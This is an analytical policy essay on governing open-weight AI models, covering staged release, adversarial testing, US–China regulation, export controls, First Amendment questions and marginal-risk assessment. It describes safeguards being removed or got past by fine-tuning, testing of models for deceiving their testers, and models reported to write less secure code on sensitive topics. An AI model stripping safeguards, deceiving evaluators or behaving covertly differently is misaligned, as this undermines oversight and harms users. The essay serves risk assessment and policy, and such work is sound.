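The developer publishes the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports it. At each point it chooses the most open option it can justify, and it may never reach full release. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models that stay on the company's servers, so it has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage. But the recommendation makes sense, because customers can adapt the model with their own data while the company can still detect misuse and revoke access. Customers do not get the privacy and permanence of holding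 the weights themselves. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether the world is ready.

### The GLM-5.3 release

Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to illustrate staged release. The company vetted security partners, who tested the model first in controlled settings. Participants included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, among them Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The model found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects. More than 1,000 were of medium or high severity, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS.

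Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, when it put them on Hugging Face. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company said the model had become better than planned at finding security holes and that it wanted to harden it before releasing the weights. In the meantime, people could use the model through a paid subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

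Z.AI publicly justified delaying the open release of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, which a researcher at Concordia AI said was, to their knowledge, a first for a Chinese lab. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports the remark and describes the protections Z.AI added. The company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.AI's competitor Anthropic, reported in late September that simple techniques often got past the remaining safeguards.

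The early trials had some value because they gave software makers a chance to fix flaws before everyone could use the model to look for them. But two weeks is a short time to repair hundreds of programs, unless the testers had reported many of the flaws well before the announcement. It is also short compared with earlier thinking about staged release, in which the NTIA quoted an estimate that substantial research on how a technology interacts with society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, when anyone could already download the model.

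It is less clear what the checks showed about the weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI published them only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations, but they don't say what result would have stopped the release or which zone the model was in. A green model must remain acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards, and two weeks of hardening probably changed little about what this model could do without them. Z.AI helped to write the framework afterwards, so the case shows that a commercial developer can stage an open release, but not that anyone applied the framework's stricter tests.

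### Testing a model that others will change

Developers have mostly tested models in the form they release. This makes sense for a closed model, which customers receive with its safeguards attached, but users of an open model may soon be running a modified version. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of evaluation practices suited to open weights. RAND researchers reviewed evaluations of 37 families of open models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one family satisfied the first four practices, and most satisfied none of the four.

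The most important addition to ordinary testing is to test what the model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such tests as necessary for assessing the worst case, but uncommon. In ordinary tests, testers ask the model questions and examine its answers. If it refuses, they learn little about what it could have said. They get a better estimate of what it can do if they remove the refusals and train it further for a harmful task. Tse and colleagues point out that this requires full access to the weights, so people outside the company who can only send the model questions cannot do it.

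Thinking Machines tested Inkling for safety before releasing it. Its staff first tested the release versions on dangerous subjects, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations then looked for specific problems, including advice that could harm vulnerable users and attempts by the model to deceive its testers. Finally, the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. Those versions did no better than open models already available, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. OpenAI tested its own open model in a broadly similar way in 2025.

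This is good evidence about Inkling, which is not among the most capable models. But if every developer used this method, each new model could pass because it was only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the danger from all open models kept growing. Tse and colleagues recognise this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A developer could compare its model with a fixed level of dangerous ability as well as with its latest rivals.

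A careful worst-case test has limits. If skilled testers spend a month retraining a model and cannot get it to help with a dangerous task, an attacker with similar skill and money will probably fail too. A better-funded attacker might succeed, and someone may later invent a better method. People can also connect the model to tools or give it documents that supply knowledge it lacks. The Singapore Consensus says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic conditions, so testers who report a pass should also state how hard they tried.

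Evaluations also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, later training, architecture, ability to use tools and act as an agent, or method of release. The last of these applies when a developer decides to publish the weights of a model it has so far sold through an API, since the earlier evaluation may have relied on controls that publication will remove.

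These triggers bind the developer, but other people produce most of the later versions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation of one model does not carry over to its derivatives, which nobody has to test before use. The gap between what testers examined and what people run grows with each generation. Worst-case testing partly addresses this, because if the original developer has examined a version with its safeguards removed, most derivatives should be no more dangerous than that version. It does not cover derivatives with substantial new abilities, and there is a strong case for giving whoever adds those abilities a duty of their own. Under the European Union's code of practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider.

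### Anthropic's position and Masnick's criticism

Anthropic wants governments to make testing before release compulsory. In a 27 July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

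Amodei's main concern is that authoritarian governments will build models stronger than America's and use them for military domination or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether they publish the weights. He is also concerned that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, or that the models will behave in ways their makers did not intend. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of these harms than closed ones.

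Amodei proposes that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He concedes that testing has to be global to work and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks this is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

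In Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick, the technology site's founder, argued that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. He singled out distillation, reasoning that if tests catch dangerous abilities, it makes no difference whether a developer obtained them that way, so a crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hinders cheaper competitors. He also warned that compulsory testing can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage, and said that attempts to vet technologies in advance have tended to work badly.

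Masnick is right that a distillation crackdown does little for the safety of a tested model. But Amodei justifies the crackdown mainly by his concern about authoritarian governments, which a release test does not address. People can reject this argument without concluding that he made it in bad faith. Whatever its purpose, a crackdown would weaken many of the open models that businesses now use, and Amodei says little about this drawback.

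Whether compulsory testing amounts to a ban depends on the pass mark, and Amodei doesn't give one. Many open models would probably pass a test of whether a model with its safeguards removed helps people do serious harm beyond what they can already do. But if the test required safeguards that no one can remove, perhaps no capable open model would pass, even though the law would never mention open weights. Amodei doesn't assume that open models must fail, since he cites early research on building models in separable parts as a possible way to make them safer. But developers need to know the standard before they decide whether to spend heavily on training an open model.

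### Who sets the standard, who pays and whether rivals wait

Axios notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI advised the government on what counts as dangerous, they might choose tests that their own products pass easily and open models cannot, perhaps without meaning to be unfair. Setting lower thresholds for open weights would make this easier to do and harder to spot.

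Developers of open models also influence policy. According to Tech Policy Press, the American government's arrangements for reviewing models before release apparently leave out open models, partly because Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned for the exemption. Z.AI helped to write a framework that would apply to its own releases. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to have independent institutes set the tests, publish their methods and test closed models as well. Leaving dangerous models untested because of that risk would let the developers who stand to gain from a release decide alone.

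Cost is a more practical problem. Testing a modified model means training it again, often several times, which takes computing power that small developers may not have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies this expense as an obstacle to evaluating the thousands of models already online. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks restrictions on access may favour large AI companies.

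The usual reply to concerns about the cost of testing is to exempt most developers from full testing. Under the Chinese framework, models well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. Models that match the strongest closed models go through standard tests, and any that exceed them get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. A company that can afford to train a model at that level can also afford to test it. These tiers protect a university that publishes a small language model, but it is less clear how they should apply to people who modify large models. A three-person team may adapt a frontier model in a weekend but be unable to afford even one worst-case test. The team could reasonably rely on the original developer's evaluation unless its changes add dangerous abilities.

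Evaluations should also give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden, as Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. The burden includes computing, staff time and disruption to a product, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes a three-step check that regulators can apply to each evaluation before requiring it. This would help with Masnick's worry about box-checking if regulators were willing to drop tests that no longer provided useful information.

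The hardest objection is that rivals may release what a cautious developer withholds. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues use the pair to show that one company can restrict a model for safety while another gives away a similar one. General benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may have differed in that ability. But the problem is real, because a cautious developer may lose customers without making anyone safer.

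How much a delay achieves depends on the developer's lead. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in two weeks, holding back for six months gives defenders only two weeks. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Project Glasswing's partners used that time to look for vulnerabilities. The time was worthwhile because people can repair software quickly, but it would help far less against a biological threat if defences take years to build.

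The developer with the most capable open model has the strongest reason to test and wait, while one that merely matches existing models has much less. This fits the idea that the burden of proof should rise with capability. But the companies under the most pressure to be careful are also those with the most to gain from publishing first. Voluntary restraint can last only while the leading developers choose it, which is why Amodei wants testing to be compulsory and international.

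## The case for government restriction of model weights

Licences, hosting policies and voluntary testing can fail to stop a developer who wants to publish a model's weights. A government can forbid the release, punish a company that goes ahead and hold its domestic rivals to the same rule. People who want governments to use this power have three aims, which they often conflate: to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, to limit dependence on foreign models, and to outlaw models built to commit a crime.

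### Three aims that call for different laws

When an open model helps criminals break into a bank, the bank and its customers pay for the damage, while the developer keeps the attention and business that the release brought. Developers therefore have too little reason to hold back unless a rule binds all of them. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, which jointly investigated Chinese models, cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. A law against dangerous capabilities would apply to any model that had them, wherever it came from.

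The argument about dependence applies even to harmless models. A company that builds on a cheap Chinese model may be making a sensible choice for itself, but if thousands of companies do the same, a foreign government gains influence over the economy, and no single company has a reason to take that into account. The developer could tighten the licence on its next version, stop publishing, or train a model to behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. *Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that China could gain ground even while American models lead on benchmarks, because cheap open models spread through factories and logistics networks, whose data then helps to improve the models.

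A ban on models built for a crime is the easiest restriction to defend. Banning an image generator trained specifically to make pictures of child abuse would barely affect honest users, and it would let the police act before anyone uses the model to make a picture. Legislators also do not have to predict what a general-purpose model might do.

Confusing the aim of reducing dependence on China with that of preventing dangerous uses leads to laws that don't achieve their purpose. If the United States barred its companies from using Kimi K3, they would depend less on China, but a criminal in another country could still download the model. A limit on dangerous capabilities would still let companies use a modest Qwen model to answer customers' questions, which is the kind of use that worries people concerned about dependence.

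### Washington after Kimi K3

American officials had considered acting against Chinese developers before Kimi K3 appeared. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill under which the government would identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copied American models, then consider sanctions. Possible sanctions included adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would mean companies need a licence to send them American goods, software or technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

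Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard where developers compare models' web-design code without knowing which model wrote it. Within days, Axios reported that parts of the US administration were reviving earlier attempts at de facto bans on foreign open models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

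Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale while switching access methods to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If proven, these accusations would justify penalties against Moonshot, but they have no bearing on whether the published weights are dangerous. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American and British government testers rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind.

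Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Four months later, officials had still "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against them, Reuters reported on 18 November in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They were discussing a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they used Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support. It might also have embarrassed the government, because one of its own websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

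The strongest new measure, a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day, during a fragile trade truce. When asked about an earlier delay in restricting chip exports, Trump had suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Diplomacy explains the administration's restraint at least as well as any judgement about open models does.

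### The House committees' report

On 20 November, the two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of seven months of document requests, company briefings and closed meetings. They used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as case studies, and reached five findings:

- American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of that use is hard to track.
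- Low cost, easy customisation and strong performance drive adoption, and the United States lacks a competitive open alternative at the same price.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the abilities of American models, and American firms help by selling training data.
- China uses open release deliberately to make other countries depend on it, and its developers have begun to charge.
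- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The committees' evidence is strongest for the first two findings. According to their figures, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, and the best American open model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it.

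The committees cite a September advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six leading Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale. They also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Such code could harm a company even if it ran the model on its own servers. Finally, the committees point to the cyber abilities of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, published in August.

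The committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen think models are worse because people can rename them and build them into other products, and they are right that this makes models harder to trace. The comparison is weaker on replacement, because switching models is easier than replacing a national telephone network. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A Chinese company also cannot switch off a copy that DoorDash already holds, so DoorDash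 depends on Chinese developers mainly for future versions.

The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. None of the recommendations' five headings calls for a general ban on private use.

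These proposals mostly fit the aim of reducing dependence. Recording a model's origin would help a company that wants to avoid Chinese models, and a good American alternative would give it something to switch to. Garbarino and Moolenaar asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But an American open model with strong hacking abilities would be as useful to criminals as a Chinese one, so promoting American models could undermine the aim of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

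### China's own debate

The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, as Webster points out. It has so far allowed them to publish, and Cheung and Wang explain why this suits a state that usually prizes control. China has far less computing power than the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it had only 5% as much. Publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to it. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. A director at Zhipu said it had to be open to enter the American market, where people "just don't accept your API".

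Security can also be a reason for openness. China's government, banks and army can run downloaded models offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. The engineer's argument is more persuasive for mass attacks than for a small group that rents enough computing power for one serious attack.

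Some Chinese scholars still want limits. At a May meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would register basic open technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would not normally publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including those whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws in computer systems. Huang's list has the same aim as the American proposals to limit dangerous capabilities, and it would apply to China's own companies.

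China's Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models, and officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. According to *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs after Kimi K3* (Yang, 2026), China was also considering tighter export controls on AI, which could appear in the next revision of its control list. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

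China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, also seeks this balance. Its 2025 version warned that defects in open models carry over to products built on them, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train models of their own. The framework is guidance, so it indicates what worries officials but does not by itself forbid a release.

In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will probably not remain free to download, but Webster thinks the government has not decided. Xi's July speech at a Shanghai conference is often read as an endorsement of open source, but he also called for security and control. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could bring a crackdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

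### Where a state can act

A government that wants to limit a model can act at several points, and most of them remain after publication.

| Where the state acts | What it can do | Who or what escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Require tests or a licence, or forbid publication | Developers in other countries |
| Hosting platform | Order it to remove a model or limit downloads | Copies people already have, and foreign sites |
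| Cloud provider | Forbid it to offer a model, or make it check large customers | People with their own machines |
| Chips | License sales and remote use, so that fewer groups can train or run large models | Small models, and chips that smugglers have moved |
| Government purchasing | Refuse products that contain a model | Everyone who does not sell to the government |
| Business users | Require disclosure, or forbid use in sensitive industries | Criminals, and companies that do not know what a supplier used |

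Acting before a model is released is by far the best way to contain a dangerous capability, but a state can do this only with developers under its control. After release, controls on cloud providers and chips are most useful for very large models. Few people could run Kimi K3 at home, so requiring cloud companies to look for suspicious use could stop some attackers, though it would do little about a small model that fits on a laptop.

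Purchasing rules and duties on business users are a good fit for reducing dependence, because large companies have lawyers, auditors and public reputations. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies watching their costs will "ignore security and safety issues." If he is right, voluntary warnings will not change much. But rules require good records of what each product contains, and Anysphere's customers did not know they were using a Moonshot model.

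### What export controls can and cannot reach

American export controls govern what leaves the country or passes to foreigners, so they are poorly suited to restricting a Chinese model that Americans download. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology but does not forbid Americans to use its weights. Adding Moonshot or DeepSeek to the list would not forbid Americans to use their weights either, although it might slow their next models.

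Publishing weights creates another gap in export controls. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed most of it, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese legal scholars have concluded that the controls do not apply to weights uploaded to a site like Hugging Face, because uploading them counts as publishing under American law.

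Cheung and Wang go further, saying that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights. It has, however, tried to use export controls on closed models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. No court has decided whether a similar order could stop an American developer from publishing weights.

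Export controls have more force over the hardware that developers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said it issued the November rule to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip sales by renting the chips in another country (BIS, 2026). The rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China.

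Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right points. The chip rule, for example, may delay a future Kimi model by making training harder, but it cannot weaken Kimi K3 or distinguish a safe release from a dangerous one. It could also give Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, since they may lack the computing power to serve foreign customers themselves.

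The government would need other powers to keep foreign models out. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its authority over technology from foreign adversaries to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. A similar order against a Chinese developer could stop paid services more easily than free downloads, which may involve no dealings with the developer. The emergency law behind these powers exempts imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020, American judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether the exemption covers model weights is an open question.

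### The First Amendment question

A law requiring permission to publish model weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

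The nearest cases are about software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption programs, including by posting the code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued, and in 1999 a federal appeal panel held, by two votes to one, that his source code was speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding. Another appeal court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

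These cases help developers less than they may seem to, because the judges considered it important that people read source code, and nobody reads billions of weights that way. Developers can reply that researchers study and exchange weights, and that training a model involves choices about what it will say. A court could accept this argument for a model that writes essays but doubt it for one that only detects engine faults.

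If model weights are not speech, the government needs only a legitimate aim and a rational way of pursuing it. If they are speech, the legal test depends on why the government is restricting them. A law against models that express certain political views would face the strictest test, which requires a compelling need and the least restrictive means. A law aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into computers without human help, would probably face a middle test. The government would have to show an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary.

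Dangerous instructions are a harder case because a model that explains how to make a pathogen does harm through the information it conveys, so a developer could argue that the law targets content. The government would answer that preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as any. Its case would be strong if tests showed that the model gave substantial help, but much weaker if the same information was already in library books.

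A ban based on a developer's nationality raises different questions, because foreign companies operating abroad do not have First Amendment rights but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. The Supreme Court affirmed that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. In January 2025 it upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because the app collected data on millions of Americans. That reasoning applies poorly to a downloaded model, which can run without sending anything to China, so the government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden behaviour.

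A licensing scheme also needs fair procedures, because it stops people before they speak instead of punishing them afterwards. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove the film unlawful, that it may hold the film back only briefly before a judge reviews it, and that the judge must decide promptly. Later cases require clear standards so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. Courts are less demanding about permits unrelated to content, such as those for large events in a park, but even these need clear standards and a way to appeal.

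These cases suggest that a law on model weights should define the dangerous capabilities, set a deadline for testing and require officials to give written reasons for a refusal. If officials missed the deadline, they would have to go to court or let the developer publish. Judges might need to hear secret evidence about weapons. The deadline would be the hardest part to settle, because testers may need months to learn what a model can do and a court may consider months too long. The law could reasonably allow more time for the few most capable models, since a wrongful release, unlike a wrongful delay, is permanent. The American government's current voluntary review avoids some of these problems because it does not formally require a licence, though a company may feel unable to refuse.

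### Narrow bans on models for sexual abuse

Bans on sexual abuse tools are a separate case because legislators have already decided that the product is wrong. The European Union added one to its AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not offer such a system on the EU market if they built it for that purpose or failed to include reasonable safeguards, and organisations may not use one to make such images.

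The ban's effect on open weights is less clear than its effect on apps. The AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, so a person who uploads only the weights may argue that they have not supplied a system. Someone who puts the same weights behind a web page with an upload button clearly has. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so giving the app away is not a defence. It is also unclear whether trained refusals count as a reasonable safeguard in a model that others can retrain.

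The AI Act's duties for users apply to professional activity, not to a person using an app at home for private purposes, so criminal law has to deal with that person. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of someone without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm.

Britain chose from the start to use criminal law against tools for generating images of child sexual abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence applies to individuals as well as companies, and it covers the file itself, so the police do not need to find an image or show that anyone sold the model. The tool must be "made or adapted" for this purpose, so a general image generator is not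 illegal merely because a criminal could misuse it, but a version fine-tuned on abuse images is.

Only the European ban covers careless companies whose general-purpose tools lack safeguards, and only the British offence covers private collectors. Neither makes it easy to find an anonymous uploader in a third country, although a host that knowingly left an illegal model online would take a serious risk.

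Such bans can also obstruct safety work. Someone who tests whether a model can make abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces one. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to let approved developers and child protection groups run these tests. Other countries that copy the offence would need a similar exception.

### Enforcement, sovereignty and retaliation

Critics say restriction cannot work once people hold copies. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that an American ban would not stop developers elsewhere from using Chinese models, would put American researchers at a disadvantage and would not reduce the threat of cyberattacks. This is a strong objection to a national ban meant to contain dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker against rules meant to reduce dependence, because those need only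 the cooperation of banks, power companies and government suppliers. It also has little force against a ban on abuse tools. People also break laws against possessing illegal images, but those laws still let the police arrest offenders and give hosts a reason to delete files.

One objection to restricting weights is that it would reduce the sovereignty of countries that cannot build frontier models themselves. These countries can rent a closed model from an American company or download an open one, often from China, as Singapore's national AI programme did when it built a model on Qwen. In June, a US government order caused Anthropic's users around the world to lose access to two models. An order like that would not cut off people who had already downloaded a model's weights. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing their strongest models, countries without their own would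 have no say in the decision and would become more dependent on foreign services.

Open weights do not make these countries fully independent either. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, writes approvingly that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Xi launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members and promised to help developing countries catch up. Still, a government that holds the weights can test them, adapt them and keep using them if relations worsen. The fairest response to the objection is to restrict only the few models dangerous enough to threaten everyone, and to let other governments help judge which those are. Most useful models would remain available, but officials in Singapore or Nairobi would still have to trust that foreign rivals were not exaggerating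 a danger to protect their own companies.

Restrictions could also provoke retaliation. Global Times quotes Chinese experts who say that an American ban would expose weaknesses in the US industry without stopping China's progress. As a state newspaper, it has an interest in that conclusion, but China could respond by restricting exports of its best models just as American companies have come to rely on them. The House committees share this concern, citing reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

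Whether Chinese export limits would be desirable depends on which aim matters most. American companies would lose access to cheap models, confirming the warnings about dependence. Criminals would also lose access to the next generation of powerful Chinese models, which would do more to contain dangerous capabilities than anything the US government could order alone. An agreement between the two governments to test the strongest models would be better than a trade fight that accidentally had the same result, because it could leave harmless models open. A broad American ban on Chinese models would make such an agreement harder to reach.

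## How much harm does an open release add?

Stopping a release does little good if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and models. Defenders and critics of open weights both use the idea, but they often disagree about a particular model because they compare it with different alternatives.

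### The steps of an assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), borrowing from how computer security specialists analyse threats. Most of the researchers work at universities and non-profits, though a few work for companies that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

An assessor first identifies the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The next two steps are to describe how much of this harm already happens without open models and what already limits it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to it, asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on two threats, with the results below.

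| Step | Finding flaws in software | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers or states automate the search for flaws | People make sexual images of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Social networks can remove the images, but the software is everywhere |
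| Added risk | No known case of criminals using an open model this way | Users can fine-tune an open model on one person, and non-experts can then use it |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can recall the general models, but hosts can remove versions made for abuse |
| Assumptions | Defenders will keep having better tools than attackers | People will go on misusing old models even if new ones have strong safeguards |

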